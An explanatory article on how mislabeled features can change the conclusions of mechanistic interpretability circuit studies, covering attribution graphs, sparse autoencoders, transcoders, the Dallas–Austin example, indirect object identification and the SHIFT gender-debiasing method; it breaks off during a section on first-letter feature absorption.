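# How a single mislabeled feature can change the conclusion of a circuit study

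## What feature labels do in a circuit study

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain the computations inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. In a circuit study, one of the field's main products, a researcher picks something a language model does, such as completing a sentence with the right city, and traces it back through the model as a chain of internal features. A feature is a direction or unit that is active on few inputs and often goes with one recognisable pattern in text. The analysis yields features as bare numbers, so somebody has to decide what each one stands for and give it a short label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". The explanation readers see is a sentence built from those labels.

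Sometimes a closer look at a feature shows that its label was wrong. Relabeling replaces the wrong label without changing the feature or its measured connections. The explanation of the circuit may then need only a small correction, or it may become a different explanation.

In March 2025, Anthropic published a version of the method in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Several other groups have since re-implemented this version.

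### From neurons to features

A transformer, the standard type of language model, reads text as tokens (words, word fragments, punctuation marks) and outputs one new token at a time. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions, for instance from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within one position, using large collections of neurons.

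Neurons would be the obvious things to label, except that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated patterns. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and smears each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second, auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activations in more readable units. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form. The auxiliary network takes a vector of activations h and computes

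z = f(W₁h + b₁), followed by h′ = W₂z + b₂

where f allows no negative values. Each entry of z is one feature. The vector z is much longer than h, often 32 times or more, and training keeps most of its entries at zero on any given input.

The types of auxiliary network differ in what h′ has to match. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), h′ has to match the input h, so the network describes a state of the model as a sum of a few active features. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it describes a computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

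### How a feature gets its label

This training does not label the features. To label one, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, record where the feature fires most strongly, and read those snippets, which are called its top-activating examples. Most also look at the output tokens that the feature directly makes more likely.

Ameisen and colleagues found two kinds of features easy to label. Input features, common in early layers, fire on a particular token or a small group of related tokens. Output features, common in late layers, push the model towards particular next tokens and get names like "say Austin". The middle layers hold more abstract features, and to label these, the team also looked at which other features each one connects to. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses test prompts that differ in the city they name and checks where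 each feature fires. Language models can also write labels, and the Anthropic team sometimes started from these but generally trusted human labels more.

All this evidence can agree and still mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, describes two features that fire when Claude has to give the colour of grass in one word. They sit in similar middle layers and fire on the same token of the prompt. Both have top-activating examples about green in computer code, and both promote green-related words, so a researcher would probably label both "green". Suppressing the first changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second has no effect. The researchers could tell them apart only by looking at what each feeds into. The second connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the numerical notation that web pages use. When the researchers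 asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The notes also describe a small test in which the researchers collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features, with only one feature in each group that altered the model's answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ordering would give 0.5. The standard evidence was barely better than guessing: top-activating examples alone scored 0.457, and adding the promoted words brought the score only to 0.446. Adding the downstream connections to the examples gave 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. The test covered only ten groups, chosen because their members looked alike, so the result overstates how poor labels are in general.

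### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build each attribution graph in stages for a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributes to the next.

The method first replaces every MLP layer with a transcoder's imitation of it. The resulting "replacement model" is a fairly loose copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts.

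To study a single prompt, they correct the copy by adding back, at each layer and position, the exact difference between the true MLP output and the imitation. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed other nodes but have no inputs of their own and cannot be labeled. They also freeze attention by recording how much each position drew on every other position in the original run and holding those amounts fixed. They do the same with the scaling factors that keep activations in range. On that prompt, the corrected copy now gives exactly the original's output, though it may use a different mechanism. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what information attention moved but not why.

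In return, what remains between features is linear, and contributions simply add up. The edge weight from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge weight = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source on this prompt and wₛₜ is the push that one unit of it gives the target, summed over all the frozen routes between them. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it fires. An edge can be negative, in which case the source holds the target down.

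Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the authors need a measure of which nodes matter. They take the table of all edge weights, drop the signs, and rescale it so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Call this normalised matrix A. Each entry is now the fraction of one node's input that comes from another. Multiplying A by itself gives the two-step routes, because an entry of A² adds up the products of fractions over every possible intermediate node. A³ does the same for three steps, and so on. Summed over routes of every length, the influence of each node on each other node is

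B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. This is the familiar geometric series, written for matrices. It causes no trouble here because edges only run forward through the model, so the powers of A eventually reach zero. A node's influence is its entry in B for the output token, or a probability-weighted average if there are several candidate tokens. With invented numbers: if "Texas" supplies half the input of "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 40% of the input of the output, that route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the influence of "Texas". A direct edge worth 0.1 would bring the total to 0.3.

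Pruning keeps the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. On a sample of 20 prompts, a node's influence predicted the effect of removing its feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the analyst groups features with similar labels and roles into supernodes and treats each supernode as a single step. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the three features went into one supernode. One attempt to automate the grouping did not produce a method that covered all the necessary cases.

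### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known graph of this kind traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. It could reach this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

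Lindsey and colleagues labeled the active features and sorted them into supernodes. Four of the "capital" features fire most strongly on that exact word, while others respond to the idea in several languages, for example in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. The "say a capital" features promote the names of capitals, or tend to fire just before one. The "Texas" features respond to various contexts related to the state, and Lindsey and colleagues note that none of them is specific to Dallas or Austin.

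In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from "state". Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features. A shortcut edge also runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin". The researchers concluded that the model reasons in two steps and that a shortcut operates alongside. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's summary for a general audience, omits the shortcut and says the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response".

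The graph describes the replacement model, so it was tested on the real one. Each test suppressed one supernode by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. When "Dallas" was suppressed, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features dropped sharply in activation while "say a capital" stayed largely active, and the top completions became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing "capital" instead weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely changed "Texas".

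For a more demanding test they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the corresponding features from another prompt, such as one about the state containing Oakland. The results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* were as follows:

| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced "Texas" | Strength | Top completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | "California" | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
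| Savannah | "Georgia" | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | "British Columbia" | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | "China" | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | "Byzantine Empire" | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

Features for places that are not US states needed much stronger steering, which the authors took as a hint that these features fit the circuit less naturally.

The finding also holds outside Claude. Hanna and colleagues repeated the California swap on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. A joint review by researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey and Ameisen, reports both the Texas step and the shortcut in the same model. The review also cautions that a graph traces a single run, so it can show how the model reached "Austin" that time without showing how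 it stores facts in general.

### What a relabeling changes

The calculations above don't use feature labels. Edge weights depend on activations and on the weights of the two networks, and node influence depends on the edge weights. Relabeling a feature therefore changes the conclusion the analyst draws from the graph without changing any of its numbers.

Suppose a second look at the "Texas" features had shown that they stand for things people associate with Austin, such as the university, the music festivals and the state capitol. The edge weights would be the same, and suppressing "Dallas" would still produce Albany and Sacramento. But the explanation would now be a chain of association, in which Dallas brings up things related to Austin and these bring up Austin, without the model ever identifying a state. The example would no longer show the two-step reasoning it was published to demonstrate.

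The swap tests alone would not have distinguished "Texas" features that mean Texas from ones that mean things near Austin. In the second case, the features from the Oakland prompt would presumably mean things near Sacramento, and swapping them in would still turn Austin into Sacramento. Two other findings count against that reading. The top-activating examples range over Texas instead of clustering on one city. Also, suppressing "capital" weakened "Say Austin" even though the "Texas" features stayed active, which would be odd if those features already represented Austin by themselves. The label "Texas" therefore has decent support from these checks on the features, and a larger edge or a higher influence score would not have added to it.

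Relabeling a feature can change the numbers only in the simplified diagrams in these papers. The diagrams group features into supernodes, and the connection between two supernodes pools the edges of their members. If an analyst moves a relabeled feature to a different supernode, the pooled values change, but the underlying graph stays the same.

### Five ways for a label to be wrong

A label can name the wrong concept. Ameisen and colleagues report that they made numerous mistakes when they labeled arithmetic features from text examples alone. They took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" because of what came next in the text. They later plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, which let them see exactly what it responds to. This feature detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which is a step toward computing the sum. A feature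 for the sum itself would also have to fire on 7 + 8. They corrected the mistake before publication.

Other labels name roughly the right subject but get its scope wrong. A label is *too narrow* when the feature covers more than the label describes. In Anthropic's 2026 notes, one feature active on a question about the colour of a sapphire seemed to mean "blue", judging by its examples and a word it promotes. But its connections led to the red, green and blue channels of computer colour codes, and a second reading of the examples showed that they concerned the three colours as a set. This mistake is easy to make, since a feature can seem specific to one input just because that input is common in the text sample.

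The label "Texas" is too broad for at least one feature that carries it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this feature fires on text about law and government in Texas. The broad label does no harm on the Dallas prompt, where the legal content is irrelevant, but it could hide that content on a question about Texas courts, where it matters. Labels of the "say X" type are prone to the same error. The Anthropic team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would be. They found none, because each candidate covered only some of the contexts in which the word comes next.

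A fourth error is to label a feature by its input when its output matters. One feature in the Dallas graph fires on landmarks in central Texas. The label "central Texas landmarks" would be accurate, but it would probably have put the feature in the "Texas" group. The feature's most relevant property on this prompt is that it promotes the word "Austin", so it was grouped under "say Austin". The two green features from the grass question show the same difference between what activates a feature and what it does.

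Finally, a label can have the wrong sign. The same graph contains a late-layer feature that typically fires just before the word "Austin". Its top-activating examples would suggest the label "say Austin", but the feature makes the word less likely. Lindsey and colleagues often saw such features in late layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. Node influence doesn't reveal this mistake because its calculation drops the signs of the edges, so a feature that suppresses "Austin" can rank as high as one that promotes it. An analyst who checks the original edge weight, which keeps its sign, will notice the mistake.

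The harm from any of these errors depends on the feature's place in the circuit. A wrong label on a minor "capital" feature would do little harm, but the whole claim about two-step reasoning depends on the "Texas" label being correct.

### Labels before interventions

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic call their feature labels "very rough interpretations". Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, write that theirs are typically much too coarse to explain when a feature fires and how strongly, but they found that even imperfect labels revealed significant structure in the graphs. Both papers treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which only experiments on the original model can confirm. The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

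Their main safeguard was to fix the labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of any intervention. Otherwise, an analyst could suppress a group of features, see what happens to the output, and then pick whichever label fits. Because the label came first, "Texas" amounts to a prediction that replacing these features with the "California" ones will change the capital in the output, and that prediction could have failed.

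The rule still leaves room for choice. The authors set the strength of each intervention largely by trial, and Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature is almost bound to weaken the features it feeds directly, because the edge weight measures that effect, so seeing it adds little confirmation. The informative results are further downstream, above all the change in the model's output.

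The labels also depend on the graph. The paper identifies output features by the words they promote, their examples and their role in the graph, so part of the evidence for a label comes from the interpretation of the circuit that the label is then used to build. The interventions usually act on a whole supernode at once, so they test whether the group behaves as its name suggests. A group can pass that test even if it contains a mislabeled feature.

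## First relabelings in small models, 2023 and 2024

Researchers were correcting feature labels before attribution graphs existed. Some of the earliest documented cases come from models far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a few features or attention heads could make up most of an explanation.

### Three features for base64

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of the 512 features in the smallest SAE seemed to fire on every token of base64 text, a form of encoded data, so "base64" was a good label for it. The next SAE had 4,096 features, three of which fired on base64 and promoted typical base64 tokens such as "zf" and "mF". An analyst going by the examples and the promoted tokens would have labeled all three "base64", and the duplication looked at first like a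 bug in the method.

Base64 encodes arbitrary data, such as an image attached to an email, using only 64 characters: the upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". The encoder takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes one character per group. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces in a row become 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. These are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as "ICAg". The result looks like random letters and digits to a human reader, whatever the original data was.

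Of the three features, one fires mostly on letters within base64 and another mostly on digits. Both promote nearly the same tokens, but the digit feature gives much less support to further digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It merges neighbouring digits, so "89" would be a single token. The token after a single-digit token therefore can't start with a digit, and the model can use this to predict the next token even when the string is random.

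The last feature followed no obvious rule, but it responded especially strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This suggested that the feature fires on base64 that encodes readable text rather than an image or other binary data. To test this, the researchers decoded the top-activating examples of all three features. An excerpt can start in the middle of a group of four characters, so for each example they picked the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. The examples for the last feature contained stretches of readable text, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit features did.

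Picking the best stretch favours the hypothesis, since a few characters can decode to something printable by chance. But the researchers applied the same procedure to all three features and found nothing in two of them. Longer stretches are also much less likely to decode to printable text by chance. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable in ASCII, the standard code for English text, so twelve random base64 characters decode to nine printable characters about once in 7,500 tries.

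The evidence is weaker on two other points. The test covered only the examples that activated the feature most strongly, and Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have one meaning at their highest activations but show several at lower ones. The researchers also tested only what makes the feature fire. They did not suppress it to see whether the model's predictions got worse specifically on base64 that contains text.

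Bricken and colleagues corrected their own first impression before they published. The old label was too broad, and replacing it changed the account of the model from one that recognises base64 three times over to one that separates base64 by type of token and by what the string encodes. "Base64" remained the right label for the single feature in the smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues use the term "feature splitting" for cases where a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones. A label that is accurate in one SAE can therefore be too broad for a very similar-looking feature in another SAE trained on the same model.

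The paper first presents the letter feature simply as the base64 feature. Only the feature's failure to fire on single digits shows that this label is too broad. Similar gaps between label and feature caused more trouble in 2024, when researchers studied features for the first letter of a word.

### The "position" signal and the word "and"

One team reexamined its own features in the base64 case. In the next case, a second team tested and revised an explanation that had been published over a year earlier.

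In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model OpenAI released in 2019, finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities, and the usual measure of performance on this task is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The average difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

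The study did not use features. Its units were attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps are as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads look back at the first "John", and induction heads look at the token right after it.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence.
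3. Name-mover heads, at the end of the sentence, look back at the names and copy one of them to the output. The information from the S-inhibition heads keeps them off "John", so they copy "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either which name is repeated or where that name first occurs. Wang and colleagues called these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences in which the position information was different. This did at least 88% as much damage as disrupting the S-inhibition heads themselves. Output from sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much. So these early heads contribute mostly position information. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads produce this signal.

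"Position" can mean several things here. In "When Mary and John", John is the fourth word, the second name, and the name after "and". Swapping the names changes all three at once, so the result can't show which one the model uses.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues reopened the question in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using SAEs trained on the attention layers of GPT-2 small. They focused on layer 5 (counting from zero), which contains induction heads, and removed its features one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features fire there across the prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. The same three stood out when they measured only the effect through the S-inhibition heads.

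The examples for all three features showed repeated words. Two of the features fired when the word had first appeared before "and", like "John" in "John and Mary". The other fired when it had first appeared after "and", like "John" in "Mary and John". This suggested relabeling the whole signal as the side of "and" on which the repeated name first appeared.

Kissane and colleagues then tested that label without using SAEs. They ran the model on an ordinary prompt but replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered prompt. If the alteration preserves the information the model needs, the model should still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

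The first alteration replaced every name with a random one, put filler text such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and added more filler between the two mentions of the repeated name. This changed the absolute positions and the distance between the mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". With these outputs the model kept 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting the outputs to zero. The second alteration changed a single word, "and" to "alongside", and the model kept only 43%.

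That result counts against each of the older readings. If the signal gave the absolute position of the name or the distance between its two mentions, the filler text should have ruined it. If it recorded whether the name came first or second in the sentence, "alongside" should have done no harm, because the order of the names was unchanged. Both tests used a zero baseline, which is a weakness because Wang and colleagues had found that it gave noisy results and avoided it in their own work. But since both tests share this weakness, it can't explain why the smaller change did more damage.

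The new label may still be slightly too narrow. Kissane and colleagues tried five other replacements for "and", and the share of the logit difference that remained was 29% with "including", 33% with "besides", 35% with a comma, 47% with "with" and 68% with "plus". "Plus" is arguably the closest of these to "and" in meaning, and a related feature in layer 3 also responds to words that had stood next to "or". Perhaps the signal tracks a name's position relative to a joining word, and "and" is just the most common one. The experiment also swapped the complete output of two layers, so it supports the label of the signal as a whole more than the label of any one feature.

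The choice of label makes no difference on standard prompts. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, for example, builds features for the same task by hand and describes this attribute as whether the indirect object comes first or second in the sentence. That description fits the model's activations well enough on prompts that always join the names with "and". The two labels make different predictions only when the wording changes, which is also when an explanation of the circuit would be most useful. Researchers have continued to test feature labels on this task, including in a 2026 audit.

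The correction also affected the interpretation of the next step in the circuit. Wang and colleagues had named the S-inhibition heads for reducing attention to the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues traced one route, from layer 5 through one S-inhibition head to one name-mover head, and measured its effect on attention to the name after "and". When the sentence began "Mary and John", the signal reduced attention to John, the repeated name, as the heads' name implies. But it increased attention to Mary when the sentence began "John and Mary". On those prompts, the head was partly promoting the right answer instead of only inhibiting the wrong one.

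Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in these attention scores over 100 prompts. This result covers only one route, and Kissane and colleagues could not extend the feature analysis to the whole circuit because their SAEs for the later layers were too inaccurate on this task. But one label can evidently depend on the label before it. As long as researchers took the incoming signal to mean "position of John", it was natural to read the next head as inhibiting John.

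### Guessing a label without seeing the text

Kissane and colleagues got their hypothesis from examples, as most analysts do. But someone who already has a label in mind tends to notice the connections that fit it and overlook the rest. To avoid this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, picked nine features at random from a transcoder for the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to label each one from its connections. They could look up the numbers of the prompts that made the feature fire and trace the circuit on those prompts, but they did not let themselves see the words. They read the examples only after settling on a label.

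This is possible because part of every connection between transcoder features is the same for all prompts. In the edge weight aₛ × wₛₜ, the activation aₛ changes with the prompt. For two features at the same token position, with no attention head in between, the other factor is

wₛₜ = dₛ · eₜ

where dₛ is the direction that the source feature writes into the residual stream, eₜ is the direction that the target feature reads from it, and the dot product measures how well they line up. Both come from the transcoders' weights. Analysts can also compute how strongly each token in the model's vocabulary would drive a feature directly, a list that Dunefsky and colleagues call its de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer, the list was headed by "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it presumably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

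One of the nine studies went almost perfectly. The analysts chose a prompt on which the feature fired strongly and traced its inputs. The current token activated first-layer features for semicolons. The token before it activated a feature for years, whose top tokens included "1973" and "1971". The token before that activated a feature connected to surnames, and an opening bracket came a few tokens earlier. The analysts guessed that the feature fired on a semicolon inside an academic citation. A second prompt also had a semicolon, a year and a bracket, along with a feature for words like "Springer" and "Neuroscience". When they then read the examples, the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which matched their guess.

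The final label was right, although one of the earlier guesses that led to it was probably wrong. The analysts had taken the token before the year to be part of a surname. That token is actually a comma, so the "surname" feature was apparently firing just after the surname. They noticed that their analysis had never turned up a comma. When they tested its effect, the feature fired at 12.5 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 on "(Leisman 1976;", so the comma hardly affects it. Checking only the last label in a chain can therefore miss an earlier mistake.

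Another study shows a label going wrong one plausible step at a time. For most of the nine features, the analysts also barred themselves from checking which first-layer features were active on the prompt, because those nearly spell out the words. Under this stricter rule, they traced the inputs of one feature on three prompts:

- On the first, the connections led to "estimated", to words for quantities such as "total" and "averaging", and to "be". They guessed a phrase like "the total is estimated to be".
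- On the second, "estimated" and "total" came up again, now with "length", "with" and "a". Several other connections, to words such as "airport" and "crowds", led nowhere. The guess became "with an estimated length".
- On the third they found "with", "a", "estimated", "yearly" and "revenue", which pointed to "with an estimated yearly revenue".

The authors settled on "with a total estimated..." as the label. Many of the strongest examples matched it, but at lower activations the feature fired on quite different text. They relabeled it as a local context feature, meaning one that responds to the type of passage rather than to a set phrase. They count this study as a failure. They write that, in hindsight, the large role of attention heads in all three circuits might have warned them that the feature depended on a wider context. All the prompts that had seemed to sharpen their guess came from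 the top of the feature's range, so the label inferred from the circuits missed what the feature did at lower activations, as a label based on top-activating examples would.

Four of the nine labels changed when the analysts saw the text:

| Label guessed from connections | Label after reading the examples | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "with a total estimated..." | A local context feature | Failure |
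| Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general, such as chemistry, psychology and economics | Failure |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |

The other five held up, including the citation feature, one for the word "All" and one for "said in an interview". Another counted as a success because the analysts had correctly predicted that it would be largely uninterpretable.

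An ordinary study would probably have hidden these errors. An analyst who had read the text about chemistry and economics first would have taken the connections to "biology" as further support for "scientific subjects", and missed that the connections alone suggested something narrower. With the text hidden, the connections and the examples are separate pieces of evidence, so agreement between them supports a label and disagreement is visible. The score itself is less informative, because nine features from one layer are a small sample, the authors graded themselves, and the label they treated as correct came mostly from top-activating examples, which can also mislead.

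The researchers had guessed that the "caught" feature responded to synonyms, because the connections led to "caught", "captured" and "catch". But the top examples contained no synonyms, and "caught" was always a participle. The feature fired at 19.97 on "He was caught" but only at 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the same sentences gave 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders had blurred a distinction that the original model makes sharply, so analysts had little chance of finding the right label from a circuit built with them, however carefully they read it.

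## Labels used for editing and labels with hidden exceptions, 2024

In the cases so far, a wrong label could mislead readers of an explanation but did not change the model. In 2024, researchers also began using labels to decide which features to delete from a model, which means a labeling mistake changes what the model does. Work from the same year found that a label can fit every example an analyst reads and still be false for particular words.

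### Finding a sparse feature circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers. They trained SAEs on the outputs of its attention and MLP layers and on the residual stream after each layer. They added error nodes for whatever the SAEs failed to reproduce, so the features and errors add up exactly to the model's activations. Their circuits therefore describe the original model, whereas attribution graphs describe a replacement model. Their circuits also average over many prompts instead of tracing one.

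To find the features that matter, the researchers use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric m, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but this one feature takes the value it has on "The teachers". Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the slope of m:

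indirect effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Here a_clean and a_patch are the feature's activations on the two prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all features at once. The estimate is too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers average the slope over ten points between the two activations. They keep the features and connections whose effects exceed a threshold. A person labels what is left only after this selection.

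One of their circuits explains how Pythia picks the verb after "The girls that the teacher sees". The verb has to agree with "girls", although "teacher" is closer. Marks and colleagues labeled four groups of features:

- Noun number detectors fire at the subject and register whether it is singular or plural.
- Clause detectors fire at the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase.
- Clause-end detectors fire where that clause or phrase ends.
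- Verb form discriminators promote either singular or plural verbs.

The number detectors influence the verb by two routes. They feed the verb form features directly, and the clause features help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model uses it. The 2025 version of the paper by Marks, Rager and colleagues adds Gemma-2-2B, which has a similar circuit and also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number.

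These labels cover only part of the behavior. The researchers chose a small circuit of 86 nodes to keep the labeling manageable. When they set everything outside it to average values, 21% of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

The labels also depend on who writes them. In a separate exercise, machine learning researchers who described Pythia features from examples often named a topic, such as "text about politics", when the feature was about grammar, such as "plural nouns". In this circuit, that mistake would leave the explanation without any step that detects whether the subject is singular or plural, though it would hardly matter in many other circuits.

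### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues then used labels to repair a classifier, with a procedure they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could classify every example correctly using either profession or gender. A balanced test set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, can show which one the classifier uses.

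A simple linear classifier trained on Pythia's activations relied mostly on gender. On the balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9% of the time.

The circuit for this classifier had 67 features. The researchers read each feature's top-activating examples and the words it promotes, and judged 55 features irrelevant to profession. Many of these detect gendered pronouns or names. One fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née". The researchers kept a feature that fires on "RN" and "nurse". After setting the 55 features to zero, they retrained the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses. For Gemma-2-2B, they inspected 46 features and removed 43.

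The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. A gender score near 50 means the classifier no longer uses gender, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
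| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Concept keywords | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
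| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The "concept keywords" classifier uses only how close a biography is to words such as "hospital" and "tenure". The two rows above it pick what to remove using the gender information in the balanced set, which is not available to SHIFT.

SHIFT with retraining performs nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. This is an impressive result for the method, but weaker evidence that the individual labels were right. Removing random features had almost no effect, probably because most of them came from outside the circuit, so the comparison mainly shows that the circuit contains the features that matter. Removing 55 of the circuit's 67 features at random would have been a harder test of the labels.

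The features chosen with balanced data come from the circuit, but any two sets of 55 features drawn from the same 67 share at least 43. SHIFT therefore reached a similar overall accuracy with a set that differed in at most 12 features. Those few features still mattered in Pythia, where choosing by label gave a worst-group accuracy 13 points higher.

### What a wrong label would do to the classifier

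An annotator could easily have labeled the "husband" and "née" feature "nursing biographies" and kept it, because every woman in the training set is a nurse. The classifier would then still have had a source of gender information. The mistake would not lower training accuracy, since gender always predicts the right answer in that set, and retraining could even give the feature more weight. The mistake would show up only on the balanced set, as errors on male nurses and female professors, but SHIFT is meant for situations where nobody has such a set.

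The opposite mistake would be to label the "nurse" feature as a gender feature and remove it, perhaps because most of its examples describe women. The classifier would lose real evidence about profession, but this error tends to show up as lower accuracy, and retraining can repair it if other features carry the same information. Something like this may have happened in Gemma, where profession accuracy was 76.0% after the removal and rose to 95.0% with retraining. If an annotator removed every trace of profession, however, the retrained classifier would have only leftover gender cues to use.

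In SHIFT, removing a feature is usually safer than keeping it when its label is uncertain. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels can vary between annotators and with the task, but they did not measure how much a different annotator would change their results.

Both mistakes treat a feature as being about either gender or profession. A single feature can represent two things at once, and its label may mention only one.

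### The S-word that a "starts with S" feature misses

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues examined features for the first letter of a word in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They tested the labels that an ordinary inspection would suggest, rather than correcting a published circuit.

The prompts gave the model a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of another word. In an SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of words activating the feature that start with S and the share of S-words that activate it.

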